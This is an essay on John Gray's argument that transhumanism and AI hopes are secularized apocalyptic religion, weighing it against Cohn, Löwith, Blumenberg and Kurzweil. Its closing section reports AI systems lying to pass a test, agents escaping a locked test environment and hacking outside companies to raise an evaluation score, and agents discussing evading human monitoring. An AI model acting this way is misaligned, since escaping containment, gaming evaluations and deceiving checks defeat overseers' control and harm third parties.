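# John Gray's Critique of Transhumanism and AI as Secularized Apocalyptic Religion

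## What does Black Mass argue, and does the argument hold?

John Gray is a British political philosopher who taught at Oxford and the London School of Economics. His publisher, Penguin, says he now writes mainly for the *New Statesman*. He argues that modern projects to remake the human condition, from communism to the attempt to defeat death with technology, continue in secular form the Christian expectation of an end of history. He made this case about politics in *Black Mass: Apocalyptic Religion and the Death of Utopia* (2007) and about science in *The Immortalization Commission* (2011), and extended it to transhumanism and artificial intelligence in later essays.

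Much of the vocabulary comes from theology. In Christian tradition, an apocalypse is the event in which God ends the present world and begins a new one, but the word is also used loosely for any world-ending event. Eschatology is the wider set of beliefs about the final events of history and humanity's ultimate fate. Millenarianism is the belief that a sudden, total transformation will soon bring collective salvation on earth. A secularization thesis claims that a modern idea, such as progress, is a religious idea restated in non-religious terms.

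Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to overcome human biological limits, including ageing and death. The Singularity is a predicted point when machine intelligence makes change so fast that it transforms human life. The inventor Ray Kurzweil dates it to 2045. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects.

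### From the End-Time to Iraq

Gray's *Black Mass* begins with the sentence "Modern politics is a chapter in the history of religion." The opening pages, which Macmillan published as an excerpt, outline the whole argument.

The argument in Black Mass starts with Jesus and his first followers. Gray thinks they believed they were living in an End-Time, when a world-shaking battle would soon destroy the forces of evil, and sickness, death, hunger, war and oppression would end. Later Christian thinkers reinterpreted the End-Time as a metaphor for a spiritual change, but the literal hope survived. In the Middle Ages it inspired mass movements of people who thought history was about to end. Gray says these believers still held that only God could bring about the new world.

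Gray claims that as Christianity declined, the hope grew "stronger and more militant". The radical Jacobins of the French Revolution and Lenin's Bolsheviks in Russia detested traditional religion, yet both were convinced that a single break in history could leave the crimes and follies of the past behind. Human action took over God's role, and science replaced scripture as the authority. Communists appealed to historical materialism, Marx's theory that economic forces drive history through set stages, and Nazis appealed to "scientific racism". Gray calls both claims to science fraudulent.

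Gray turns next to the planners of the Iraq war, a part of the book that Behrent (2007) retraces in detail in *Mugged by Reality—Again*. Margaret Thatcher's government came to believe that its free-market policies would work anywhere. Then communism collapsed, and Western leaders took the collapse as proof that every country was converging on liberal democracy. By 2003 the American neoconservatives thought they only had to hasten this convergence, by force where necessary. For Gray, that attempt ended in the wreckage of Fallujah, and so did the age of utopias. Behrent finds the earlier parts of Gray's history "very much old hat", because Cold War liberals such as Raymond Aron and Jacob Talmon had already described communism and Nazism as secular religions. Gray adds the charge that liberalism, which those writers offered as the remedy, is a secular religion too.

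Gray's last and largest step is to extend the diagnosis to liberal humanists who expect no revolution and think of progress as slow and piecemeal. He writes that the belief that the world is about to end and the belief that it is gradually improving may seem like opposites, but "at bottom they are not so different". Both are "myths, which answer the human need for meaning". This step turns a thesis about revolutionaries into one about nearly everyone in the modern West, but Gray offers less support for it than for any other step.

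### Cohn's five marks, tried on Münster

Gray's medieval material owes a great deal to the historian Norman Cohn, who, as the British Academy's *Norman Rufus Colin Cohn* (2009) recalls, traced the apocalyptic beliefs of Nazis and Communists back to medieval heresy. Cohn, in *The Pursuit of the Millennium*, first published in 1957, gives a definition precise enough to test cases against. Millenarian movements, he says, picture salvation as:

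- collective, in that the faithful enjoy it as a group;
- terrestrial, in that it happens on this earth and not in heaven;
- imminent, in that it will come soon and suddenly;
- total, in that it brings perfection and no mere improvement;
- miraculous, in that supernatural agencies accomplish it or help to.

The Anabaptist movement in the German city of Münster in 1534 meets all five. Anabaptists rejected infant baptism and baptised adults. The movement's prophet was a Dutch baker, Jan Matthys, who sent followers out in pairs as Christ had sent the disciples. According to Christianity Today's *Reformation Apocalypticism* (1999), two of them, including John of Leiden, found a leading preacher in Münster already teaching similar ideas to large crowds. When Matthys heard this, he had a new vision that the New Jerusalem would rise in Münster instead of Strasbourg, where an earlier prophet had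 placed it. The election of 23 February 1534 gave the Anabaptists supreme power in the city, according to Bax's *Rise and Fall of the Anabaptists*. John of Leiden later ruled Münster as king, until the bishop's army retook it in 1535.

Salvation in Münster was collective, since it belonged to the community of the rebaptised, and the prophets threatened doubters with hell. It was terrestrial, since believers expected it in the city itself, and they thought it imminent enough to move there. It was total, because the new rulers remade property and marriage as well as worship. It was also miraculous, because Matthys took his directions from visions.

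Bolshevism plausibly keeps the first four marks and drops the fifth, supernatural help. It relied instead on the laws of history, which Lenin, in Gray's words, was sure he was "expediting". Gray has to show that these laws served the same purpose as God, an interpretation that a historian could fairly dispute. Belief in gradual progress fits the definition much less well. It is collective and terrestrial, but a reformer who hopes for somewhat better hospitals in thirty years expects nothing imminent, total or miraculous. Cohn, the historian on whom Gray draws, excludes "mere improvement" in his wording on totality, so such a reformer is not a millenarian by his definition.

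Cohn's evidence also complicates the contrast between medieval believers who waited for God and modern ones who act for themselves. Thomas Müntzer, a preacher who became a leader in the German Peasants' War, taught that the Elect must prepare the Millennium by force of arms. In July 1524 he preached before Duke John of Saxony and warned the princes not to pretend that "God's might will do it without your laying on with the sword". His example makes religious and secular revolutionaries look more alike than Gray's opening pages do. It also makes it harder to say that the decline of Christianity produced the militancy, because Müntzer preached more than two and a half centuries before the Jacobins.

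*Black Mass* (2007) is a book about politics, not a theory of AI. Its chapters run from "The Death of Utopia" through "The Americanization of the Apocalypse" to "Post-Apocalypse". The Hedgehog Review's *John Gray's Black Mass* (2008) identifies its most immediate target as the Iraq policy of Tony Blair and George W. Bush, with utopianism in general and millenarian Christianity behind it. Transhumanism and AI appear neither in Gray's opening pages nor in the long reviews. The closest they come is a belief Gray ascribes to modern politics, that knowledge can deliver humanity "from immemorial evils". That phrase could also cover Kurzweil, or the Soviet God-builders who hoped science would defeat death, and Gray did later extend it that way.

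### Origin and truth

Reviewing *Black Mass* in the London Review of Books, Malcolm Bull argues that Gray conflates the historical claim that the idea of progress began inside the apocalyptic tradition with the claim that all theories of progress are ill-founded. Gray implies throughout that the first claim establishes the second, Bull writes, but "there is no argument to this effect". Judging a belief false because of its origin alone would be the genetic fallacy. Bull points out that the same reasoning would rule out many other concepts with religious precursors, such as canon, sovereignty and creation, which scholars in the humanities use every day and nobody considers unusable for that reason.

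Gray has separate grounds for doubting progress. He accepts that knowledge accumulates, but says that people "do not become any more civilised" as a result. He adds that people can always lose what they have gained, and that humanity cannot advance because it is not an agent with purposes. Bull answers that societies plainly do learn lasting habits, such as driving on one side of the road, and that researchers can add up benefits for some groups even if they cannot do so for the whole species. He also objects to Gray's own view of history as "recurring gain and loss". If Gray means that gains and losses cancel out, Bull argues, the balance would have to be improbably exact, and Gray would have to add them up, which he has said is impossible.

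The last reply is the best of them. The traffic rule is a weak example, because Gray worries that barbarism will return, and a country whose drivers obey the rules can still commit a massacre. But Gray is right about progress if moral gains never last and wrong if some do, whether or not the idea of progress descends from the apocalyptic beliefs of Jesus and John of Leiden.

### Löwith and Blumenberg on where progress came from

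The historical claim is in dispute too. Its classic statement is *Meaning in History* (1949) by the German philosopher Karl Löwith. *The Theological Implications of the Philosophy of History*, Löwith's short summary of the book, starts with the Greeks, who saw in history the same cycle of growth and decay that they saw in nature. After destroying Carthage, the Roman general Scipio reflected that Rome would one day meet the same doom, and the historian Polybius admired him for it. Neither man thought history was moving toward a goal, but the Hebrew prophets did, and Christians inherited from them the idea of a future that would fulfil and explain everything before it.

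Löwith places the modern turn between Bossuet's *Discourse on Universal History* (1681), in which God's providence still directed events, and Voltaire's *Essay on the Manners and Mind of Nations* (1756), in which human will and reason did. Voltaire set out to continue Bossuet's book and ended up refuting it, but in Löwith's view he kept its essential element, the prospect of future fulfilment for the whole course of history. Löwith argues that only someone who presupposes such a goal can read scattered events as a single meaningful story. He therefore concludes of modern believers in a better world that "we are still Jews and Christians", however little they think of themselves that way.

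Hans Blumenberg replied in *The Legitimacy of the Modern Age*, first published in German in 1966. His main objection is that eschatology concerns an event that breaks into history from outside, while the idea of progress extends something already happening at every moment into a future within history. It is hard to see how one expectation could turn into the other.

Blumenberg also objects that by the time the idea of progress appeared, the Last Judgment inspired more dread than hope, and the Church had long been praying for the end to be postponed. People who wanted to hope for something in this world had to find new grounds for it, and Blumenberg thinks they found them in experience. Astronomers could measure more accurately when they had observations from a longer period, so knowledge visibly grew across generations. Writers who had argued over whether the moderns could equal the ancients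 began to think the moderns could.

Blumenberg uses the term "reoccupation" to explain why progress so often sounds like eschatology if it did not come from it. Europeans had learned from Christianity to ask what history as a whole is for, and Christianity had answered with a story that ran from Creation to Judgment. As belief in that answer weakened, people kept asking the question. Thinkers then tried to answer it with the idea of progress, which had been a modest generalisation from astronomy and scientific method, and stretched the idea well beyond its evidence.

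Bull takes from Blumenberg a distinction between transposition, reoccupation and borrowed language. Suppose a party newspaper in 1920 promises its readers "a new world". If the editor holds the Christian belief with God taken out, the idea has been carried over from religion, which is transposition. If the party has its own economic theory but has stretched it into an account of where all of history is heading, because readers expect one, that is reoccupation. If the editor means shorter hours and cheaper bread and has no better phrase, only the language is religious. Bull complains that Gray treats all three alike, so that even Bush's phrase "axis of evil" counts as theology.

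Gray needs to show that religious ideas were transposed into secular ones. He may be able to do so for violent revolution, since even Blumenberg allows that a revolutionary tribunal sitting in judgment on its enemies might correspond to a secularized eschatology. Blumenberg does not allow this for progress, and his reason also bears on Gray's charge of violence. Descartes expected to complete physics and medicine in his own lifetime. "Infinite progress", the idea that the work never finishes, arose as a form of resignation after such hopes failed. It also offers some protection, because people who believe they know history's final goal can feel entitled to use everyone else as a means to it, and infinite progress has no final goal. On this account, gradualism is close to the opposite of apocalyptic politics, which is a serious difficulty for Gray's claim that the two are fundamentally alike.

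Scholars have not settled the dispute. Detlaf's *Karl Löwith's secularization thesis in the light of Hans Blumenberg's critique* defends Löwith against the accusation that he treats ideas as fixed substances passing from one owner to the next. Gordon's *Secularization, Genealogy, and the Legitimacy of the Modern Age* (2019) aims to build on Blumenberg's work without repeating his errors. Still, Gray wrote as though Löwith's side had won, even though Blumenberg has the stronger argument about gradual progress.

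### What could count against the thesis?

Gray's theory is hard to refute because it finds apocalyptic religion in both sudden revolution and slow improvement. In *Liberal portions of blame*, the Times Higher Education reviewer complained that, by Gray's account, people who can find no utopia in their own pragmatic views must be either mildly deluded, in which case his book will cure them, or too deluded to notice.

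The Iraq war illustrates the problem. Behrent observes that neoconservatives often explained themselves in the language of power politics, and that Robert Kagan, one of their best-known writers, described a dangerous world in which the strongest state must be ready to fight. That view is gloomy and promises no utopia. If hope for universal democracy confirms Gray's thesis, but fear of permanent emergency does not weaken it, the war cannot serve as evidence either way.

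A narrower version of the thesis is that movements expecting imminent and total change on earth are unusually prone to mass violence. This version is stronger because evidence could refute it. Münster fits, but Cohn records millenarians of every temper, down to "the mildest pacifism". The Franciscan Spirituals of the thirteenth century, many of them from rich families, gave up their wealth and looked forward to an age of prayer and voluntary poverty. Cohn looks for the violent kind among the rootless poor, in times of mass disorientation. So the belief alone does not predict violence, and even the narrower thesis needs social conditions that Gray's opening pages leave out.

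Gray made one claim that events could contradict, that the age of utopias was over. Behrent asked at the time why utopianism should die if it is religion in disguise and religion is a permanent human need. Gray's premises allow no good answer, and in his later essays he treats transhumanism as a thriving utopian faith.

### When origins matter

The genetic fallacy has limits, because the origin of a belief is a poor guide to its truth when there is other evidence but a much better one when there is none. Suppose someone announces that the world will be transformed next year, based only on an old story and a wish for it to be true. People would believe this whether or not it was correct, so the best available evidence is the record of similar announcements. A reviewer of Cohn in The New York Review of Books described that record for apocalyptic prophecy as "100 percent failure".

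Past failed predictions count against a new one only if it rests on the same sort of grounds. People once read comets as omens of catastrophe, but that history has no bearing on an astronomer's calculation of when a comet will return, because the calculation rests on observations that anyone can check.

This suggests a better order for Gray's argument than the one Bull attacked. Prospect's *The case for minor utopias* reports that Gray considers utopias expressions of faith because there is "no rational basis" for thinking that people can radically transform their condition. On this version, the argument starts from the lack of a rational basis, then uses religious ancestry to explain why so many people believed anyway. This order works well for communism. Critics could show that historical materialism had failed as a science by examining its predictions and the Soviet economy, without knowing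 about Münster. The resemblance to a millenarian sect then helped to explain why intelligent people had stayed loyal for so long. But the lack of a rational basis has to be shown separately for each project, and medieval history can't establish it.

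## How did Gray extend the argument to transhumanism and the Singularity?

In *The Immortalization Commission*, Gray (2011) turned from politics to the hope that science would defeat death. He tells two long stories about people who looked to science for what religion had promised, then adds a short final part on their modern successors. He traces both stories to Darwin. If natural selection produced humans as it produced other animals, nothing suggests that a person outlives the body or that the species will last. Many people who had lost their faith could not bear that conclusion.

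### Séances and a refrigerator

The book opens at a séance in London on 16 January 1874. Charles Darwin found it "hot and tiring" and left early. Another guest, Frederic Myers, later helped to found the Society for Psychical Research, whose first president was the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick. The society exposed many frauds. Its members wanted scientific proof of an afterlife, and Myers suggested that signs of a group of dead people deliberately acting together would provide it.

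After Myers died in 1901, women in England, India and the United States began to produce texts that seemed to come from him. They used automatic writing, in which the hand moves without the writer consciously composing. Researchers then searched the scripts for cross-references. If a medium in India wrote half of an allusion and a medium in Cambridge wrote the other half, they reasoned, some third mind must have divided it. Gray's simpler explanation is that the mediums and their interpreters knew the same Bible, classical quotations and English poets, so they were bound to find connections. In one script, interpreters took the words "You Donkey!" as a reference to Palm Sunday, when Jesus rode into Jerusalem on an ass. In 1904, researchers opened a sealed letter that Myers had left behind, and it did not match the scripts.

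The second part covers the God-builders, a group of Bolshevik intellectuals and allies in Russia who believed science would give humans godlike powers, including immortality. They included the writer Maxim Gorky, Anatoly Lunacharsky, who ran education in the government, and Leonid Krasin, who ran trade. When Lenin died in 1924, Lunacharsky and Krasin were leading figures in the Immortalization Commission, which organised his funeral. Krasin hoped that scientists might one day revive Lenin's corpse. In *Are Sergey Brin And Mark Zuckerberg God-Builders?*, Gray describes how Krasin tried to freeze it with a refrigerator imported from Germany. Condensation made the body decay faster, and embalmers took over.

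Another account of why Lenin lies in Red Square is more political. According to the London Review of Books' *Lenin's Embalmers*, Stalin pressed for preserving the body, saying that comrades in the provinces found it unthinkable to cremate a Russian. Lev Kamenev, a member of the Politburo, objected that this resembled the "priest-mongering" Lenin had denounced. The two accounts are compatible, since Krasin may have wanted to resurrect Lenin and Stalin to keep his body as a relic. But if Stalin's wishes decided the matter, the mausoleum is weak evidence that the Soviet leadership hoped to conquer death.

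Gray makes the much larger claim that the dream of remaking humanity to overcome death helped inspire Soviet mass murder. Several reviewers objected. New Humanist complained that the evidence centres on the esoteric interests of a few individuals, and that Gray wrongly calls Gorky a Bolshevik leader. Publishers Weekly called the argument "free-associated rather than reasoned". Gray himself notes that Lenin always kept his distance from the God-builders, which makes it harder to argue that they were central to the regime Lenin founded.

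Gray turns to modern immortalists only in the third part, "Sweet Mortality", which also covers climate change. Theos, a religious think tank, described it as in effect "a short postscript". Here Gray writes that philosophies of progress are "secular religions of salvation in time", and that the Singularity is one too. The reviewer in BMJ's *Book Review* thought there might be something in this but found it "woefully underargued", and complained that the book contains almost nothing about science or about cheating death. The historian Edward Tenner was friendlier, but in *Do You Want to Live Forever?* he described Gray's method as exposing cryonics and the Singularity through their "tainted lineage" of English ineffectuality and Soviet carnage.

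Tenner's phrase describes the genetic fallacy, though he did not mean it as a complaint. The failure of a refrigerator in 1924 does not show whether biologists can slow ageing now. Gray's history is well worth reading, and The Daily Beast's *Human Quest for Immortality* called the book "beautifully conceived and executed", but the history does not establish whether Kurzweil is wrong.

### From Fedorov to Mountain View

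Gray traces the link between religion and transhumanism to Nikolai Fedorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox mystic who thought that science should physically resurrect everyone who had ever lived. His followers, the cosmists, saw space travel as the path to immortality. One of them, the rocket engineer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, helped bring cosmist ideas into the Soviet space programme. The slogan "Dead of the world, unite!" appeared in a cosmist manifesto published in Petrograd in 1920.

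In *Dear Google, please solve death*, Gray (2017) sees the same promise in that slogan and in a demonstration in February 2014, when transhumanists stood outside Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, with placards asking the company to solve death. Google had hired Kurzweil as a director of engineering in 2012. Gray calls the Singularity a recycled version of the apocalypse that some American Christians expect, and the ascent of minds into cyberspace "a high-tech Rapture". He points out that Fedorov wanted to resurrect everybody, while his Bolshevik disciples were most interested in exceptional people such as Lenin. Gray expects life extension under capitalism to be just as selective, because it will be expensive.

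Gray shows a stronger link to religion for Fedorov in Russia than for Kurzweil in California. Fedorov freely acknowledged that he was restating a Christian promise, so his case is a plain example of what Bull calls transposition. For Kurzweil, Gray shows only a resemblance. He compares Kurzweil's cosmic mind with ideas from theosophy and from the Jesuit Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, who thought the universe was evolving towards a single self-aware being, but admits that nothing in Kurzweil's work suggests he has read these earlier writers.

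New Lines Magazine's *The Russian Ascetic Who Reached for Immortality* reports that many transhumanists regard Fedorov as their founding saint. The investor Peter Thiel brought up cosmism himself in a 2024 conversation with Gray, *John Gray and Peter Thiel*. He said its followers felt obliged to resurrect the dead because science would otherwise be inferior to Christianity, and he regretted that mainstream science had lost such ambitions.

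### What Kurzweil predicts

Gray's most careful treatment of Kurzweil is his 2011 essay in The New York Review of Books about *Transcend*, a health manual by Kurzweil and Terry Grossman. The manual offers diets, supplements and blood tests to keep readers alive until better technology arrives. Kurzweil had set out the rest of the plan in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Nanobots, robots that work at the molecular level, would repair the body and reverse ageing. Machine intelligence inside the brain would grow until it exceeded the biological part, and people would store their minds as software. Finally, intelligence would spread until it saturated the universe.

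In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil still expects AI to reach human level by 2029 and the Singularity to come by 2045. He also thinks that around the start of the 2030s, medicine will begin to add more than a year of life expectancy each year for people who use it diligently.

This forecast fits Norman Cohn's definition of millenarianism far better than belief in gradual progress does. Kurzweil expects a transformation of the whole species, in this universe, by a stated date, and he expects it to change nearly everything. The forecast lacks only the supernatural help that Cohn's definition includes. Gray's comparison is therefore most plausible here, and he rightly adds, "By themselves these affinities do not invalidate Kurzweil's arguments." He does not say that the technology is impossible, and elsewhere he grants that major advances in life extension are likely fairly soon.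 His case rests on four objections that do not depend on the comparison with religion.

### Evolution and "order"

Kurzweil presents the Singularity as the next step in evolution, which he thinks moves towards greater "order". Gray replies that Darwin's theory has no place for a goal. Natural selection keeps whatever reproduces well in a given environment, and sometimes the simpler organism does better. Kurzweil adds a purpose to this process, calls movement towards the purpose progress, and concludes that human beings exist to promote it. Nothing in biology supports any of these additions. (Darwin was not always strict about this either. As The New Republic's *Bad Faith* notes, Gray later rebuked him for writing that natural selection tends towards "perfection".)

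Gray is right, but his argument undermines only Kurzweil's claim that people have scientific grounds to welcome the Singularity. An engineer could forecast nanobots by 2045 without any view about the purpose of evolution, just as people built aeroplanes without believing that nature intended them to fly. Kurzweil's prediction that the Singularity will happen depends on trends in computing and medicine, which Gray does not address.

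Kurzweil defines order as "information that fits a purpose". Gray replies that there are many kinds of order and people have no reason to value all of them. A well-run prison camp is orderly in Kurzweil's sense, since its records and timetables fit a purpose. Kurzweil also says that the essence of being human is to reach beyond limits, but this doesn't establish which limits people should exceed. Nietzsche, for example, thought compassion was a limit that higher humans should leave behind. Gray argues that Kurzweil can't reject this view by appealing to human nature, because he wants to transcend human nature too.

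The highest order in Kurzweil's scheme is a kind of cosmic consciousness in which separate individuals as we know them disappear. Gray thinks most of what people value would disappear with them, since love and courage require people who differ from one another and can lose one another. He thinks even a partial merger could go badly, and cites George Eliot's story "The Lifted Veil", whose narrator can read other people's thoughts and is repelled by what he finds. If whole populations shared their moods, as one enthusiast for linked brains hoped, hatred would spread as easily as goodwill.

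This is a good objection to merging minds, but it doesn't apply to someone who wants to live two hundred healthy years as the same separate person. Gray tries to extend it by saying that any plausible account of the human good must include the limitations to which sympathy responds. But doctors removed one such limitation when they eradicated smallpox, and nobody thinks that diminished compassion. Gray's point would apply only if people lost almost all their vulnerability, and he himself gives good reasons to think they won't.

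### Is the file the person?

Mind uploading means copying the information in a brain into a computer in the hope that the person survives there. Gray objects that "the file is not the person", because a file leaves out whatever programmers cannot turn into data. He says that only a shadow survives, with less self-awareness than the ghosts of Greek myth.

Gray quotes Kurzweil's reply. The matter in a living body is always changing, so a person who survives from one decade to the next cannot be a fixed collection of matter. Kurzweil, who calls himself a "patternist", argues that a pattern persists instead. If another medium could carry the same pattern, he sees no reason to say that the person has died, just as a novel survives the loss of its manuscript if someone has made an accurate copy.

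Gray says that a file omits everything about a person that is not information, but a patternist thinks that everything essential about a person is information. Gray's objection assumes that the patternist is wrong. To show it, he would have to name something essential that the file omits. Consciousness is his obvious candidate, but he offers no argument that a running copy must lack it, and elsewhere he has kept an open mind about conscious machines. His objection is stronger against a file that is only stored on a disk. Nobody should think that such a file is having experiences, and Kurzweil's phrase "mind file" blurs the difference between storing a description of a brain and running a process that does what the brain did.

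Gray's own view of the self makes his position harder to defend. According to *Dreams of Heaven* in First Things, he argues in *The Immortalization Commission* for David Hume's theory that a person is only a changing bundle of experiences, with continuities of memory and behaviour. On that theory, a copy with the right memories and habits has a claim to be the same person, much as that person's self next year does. Gray instead thinks that if there are only continuities, it is unclear why anyone should care about a later self that might be unrecognisable. That objection may hold for a ghost in paradise, but an accurate upload would by definition be highly recognisable at first.

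Duplication provides a better argument against patternism. Suppose technicians run one scan on two machines. Both copies remember the same childhood, but they are two people, and within an hour they have different experiences. They cannot both be identical with the one original, and neither has the better claim. If the original is still alive, it seems odd to tell him that he may now die without loss. The philosopher Derek Parfit, who discussed such cases in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concluded that identity matters less than people suppose and that they should care about psychological continuity instead. A patternist can accept this conclusion, but must then give up the simple promise that *you* will live forever. The dispute is still open, and the history of Gnosticism cannot settle it because it is about what makes someone the same person.

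### Wars, bankruptcies and power cuts

Gray's most practical objection is that an uploaded mind would still depend on matter. Disks decay, and computers need electricity, spare parts and somebody to maintain them. Kurzweil concedes that software does not necessarily last forever, so he hopes for an intelligence that spreads through the universe. But an intelligent universe would presumably still come to an end, like the present one.

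Gray also argues that technology needs a stable society. He recalls meeting some advocates of cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope that later doctors can revive them, in California in the 1980s. He asked how long the necessary science would take, and they said not much more than a century. He then asked them to consider the previous hundred years or so, which had included a civil war, two world wars and the Great Depression. He reasoned that storage companies would surely go bust, the power might fail, and the laws protecting the bodies might vanish along with the United States. Gray writes that the cryonicists looked at him blankly.

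Only Gray's side of this conversation survives, but simple arithmetic supports his point. Suppose a cryonics company has a one per cent chance each year of failing in a way that destroys the bodies it stores. Its chance of lasting a century without such a failure is about 37 per cent, or about 13 per cent if the annual risk is two per cent. Neither figure accounts for the possibility that revival is impossible. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a risk that seems negligible in any one year can become large over the time cryonics requires.

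Cryonicists can answer that a small chance of revival is better than cremation, which offers none. An upload could have better odds, because its owners could keep copies on several continents. Gray has therefore refuted literal immortality and shown that people who plan for centuries ought to think about politics, but he hasn't shown that a longer and more secure life would be worthless.

He combines this objection with a charge that fits it badly. He says transhumanists believe that people are sparks of consciousness who can escape from flesh, an idea that comes from Platonism and Gnosticism and contradicts scientific materialism. Some of Kurzweil's language about infusing the universe with "spirit" gives some grounds for this charge. But the hope of moving from a brain to a computer or a robot body, though doubtful, is still materialist, because it involves moving from one material thing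 to another.

### "Techno-monotheism"

In *Seven Types of Atheism*, Gray (2018) places transhumanism among the atheisms that make a religion out of science, alongside dialectical materialism and Mesmerism, a theory of healing by "animal magnetism". The chapter ends with a section titled "Transhumanism as techno-monotheism". In *Seven Atheisms*, a theologian's guide to Gray's book, Walker (2019) summarises the sequence from Trotsky, who expected communism to produce a new man, to Kurzweil, who expects man and machine to merge.

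Gray most clearly explains why he links transhumanism to monotheism, and not just to religion, in his New Statesman review of *Homo Deus*, in which the historian Yuval Noah Harari predicts that humanity will upgrade itself into a god. Gray repeats his argument against progress, that humanity is not an agent and there are only human beings, with their old hatreds and incompatible aims. He thinks the idea of a single humankind pursuing common ends through history is a relic of belief in one God, and that polytheists had no such idea. In his view, governments, corporations, criminal cartels and religious cults would each make superior beings to suit themselves, and some of these beings would escape their makers' control. Gray calls the result a "warring pantheon" and refers curious readers to Homer.

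This is probably the most useful thing Gray says about transhumanism, and it doesn't depend on theology. When a writer says that "we" will redesign ourselves, it is fair to ask who will do it and to whom. But Gray overstates the point. Rival states cooperated to eradicate smallpox, so people can sometimes pursue a common end without being a single agent. The label also fits Kurzweil's vision of a universe with one purpose, but not that of Max More, a philosopher who, by Gray's own account, imagines each uploaded mind designing a body and surroundings to its own taste.

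### How transhumanists answer

More generally answers the charge that transhumanism is a religion by saying that transhumanists seek continual improvement and reject a final, perfect state. He coined "extropia" to distinguish this open-ended aim from utopia. If he is right about the movement, it resembles Blumenberg's "infinite progress" more than the New Jerusalem, and it is not total in Cohn's sense. Kurzweil is harder to defend in this way because he gives a date for the Singularity and a destination for the cosmos.

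In "A History of Transhumanist Thought" (2005), the Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom gave transhumanism a different ancestry. He begins with the ancient wish to escape death in the Epic of Gilgamesh, but he roots transhumanism itself in the rational humanism of the Renaissance and the Enlightenment. This would not persuade Gray, who regards Enlightenment humanism as Christianity in disguise, so the argument about transhumanism becomes the older argument about progress. *The New Republic*'s reviewer asked "So what?" of such resemblances and recalled the historian Peter Gay's phrase for exaggerated continuities, "the fallacy of spurious persistence".

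Abdul, in *Reflections on James Hughes' Problems of Transhumanism (Part 2)*, reports a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association in which 93 per cent of respondents expected progress to come from human accomplishment and not from divine intervention or grace. Two-thirds called themselves atheist, agnostic, secular humanist or non-theist, about a quarter were religious in some sense, and roughly one per cent gave transhumanism as their religion. These answers show that few respondents consciously treated transhumanism as a religion, but they cannot settle Gray's thesis, since he thinks most secular people have inherited religious hopes without noticing.

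Hughes, a sociologist and leading transhumanist who considers himself an atheist Buddhist, is untroubled by the religious minority among transhumanists. He thinks speculation about superintelligent beings may give natural theology, the attempt to reason about God from nature alone, a stronger basis than it had in the eighteenth century.

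## What does Gray himself think about the dangers of AI?

Gray came to see AI as a danger only gradually. In the 2015 VICE interview *Through Flaws in the Machine, Robots May Develop "Souls"*, he predicted that robots would develop flaws and, through them, consciousness, and that nobody would ever control the process. He welcomed this ("That's good, from my point of view") because he cherished the imperfections that Silicon Valley wanted to remove.

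### A "hypothetical" risk

Gray's 2017 essay on transhumanism contains a short passage on AI risk. Peter Thiel and Elon Musk had given money to research on the subject, and Gray suspected they were influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation. He fairly described the worry that a superintelligent machine might escape its programming and pursue its own ends, and that it could be deadly without being hostile if it did not care whether humans survived. Gray did not dispute any of this, but he asked why reducing a "hypothetical" risk to the species should be more rational than making living people happier.

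Gray distrusts what Jeremy Bentham called "moral arithmetic". If a trillion people could live in the future, and a research grant cuts the chance of losing that future by one in a million, the expected gain is a million lives. By this arithmetic, the grant is better than a programme that would certainly save a hundred thousand people today. In October 2023, in Conversations with Tyler's *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism (Ep. 198)*, Gray called reasoning about millions of years ahead unsound because too much of it is speculative. He would rather plan for the next 50 or 100 years, and if he had a billion dollars to give away, he would spend it on conserving animals such as gorillas and tigers.

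This objection is reasonable if the danger is remote, but much weaker if it is close, because then the people at risk are already alive. In 2026 Gray cited an estimate by the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction within a few decades. A 10 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Gray has never said that he withdrew his 2017 question, but his later essays no longer treat the risk as hypothetical.

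### Good changes his mind

*The human era is ending* (Gray, 2023), a review of a new edition of James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, shows the change plainly. Gray begins with I. J. Good, a mathematician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker. In 1965 Good defined an ultra-intelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and thought human survival depended on building the first ultra-intelligent machine early.

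By 1998 Good had reversed himself. Writing of himself in the third person, he suspected that "survival" in his earlier claim should read "extinction", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines. "He thinks we are lemmings," he wrote. Gray explains that Good expected the machines to rewrite their own programming as they improved and to weaken or outwit any rules that kept them friendly, but did not expect them to hate us.

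Gray writes that "the echoes of religion are unmistakable" and admits that it is tempting to use his favourite explanation and treat Kurzweil's hopes and Barrat's fears as competing myths about the end of the world. He resists because he finds Barrat "rigorously empirical" about the grounds for alarm, and he concludes that there is "little doubt" that AI threatens humankind. He judged the fear of AI on its evidence despite its resemblance to religion, which is what Bull had complained he failed to do with the belief in progress.

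"Rigorously empirical" is a generous description of Barrat's case, though. Gray quotes evidence that GPT-3 and GPT-4, two of OpenAI's language models, acquired skills nobody had planned, and that other models did harmful things, such as lying to get past a test meant to keep machines out. These cases show that designers could not predict what they had built. The claim about extinction also depends on Good's argument, which is reasoning rather than observation.

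Better evidence came in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies. They did this to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. These break-ins are far from extinction, but the agents evaded restrictions in pursuit of a goal, without any sign of malice, much as Good had feared.

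Gray had already hardened his view by then. In *AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, his April 2026 review of Sebastian Mallaby's book about Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, he wrote that AI systems "are fast passing the point where humans can understand or control them". Some of his evidence is weak. He describes Moltbook, a forum where AI agents discussed evading human monitoring and founded a religion called Crustafarianism, but adds that some people suspected humans of hacking it.

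Gray expects AI to impoverish translators, solicitors and accountants as tractors impoverished farm labourers, only faster, and he expects a new revolutionary politics to follow. He thinks chatbots will replace friends and that people will lose the experience of living as "a fleshly, mortal creature". He also fears automated war, though neither essay predicts extinction. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov prevented a possible nuclear war by distrusting a faulty satellite warning, and Gray doubts that a person will always be there to do the same.

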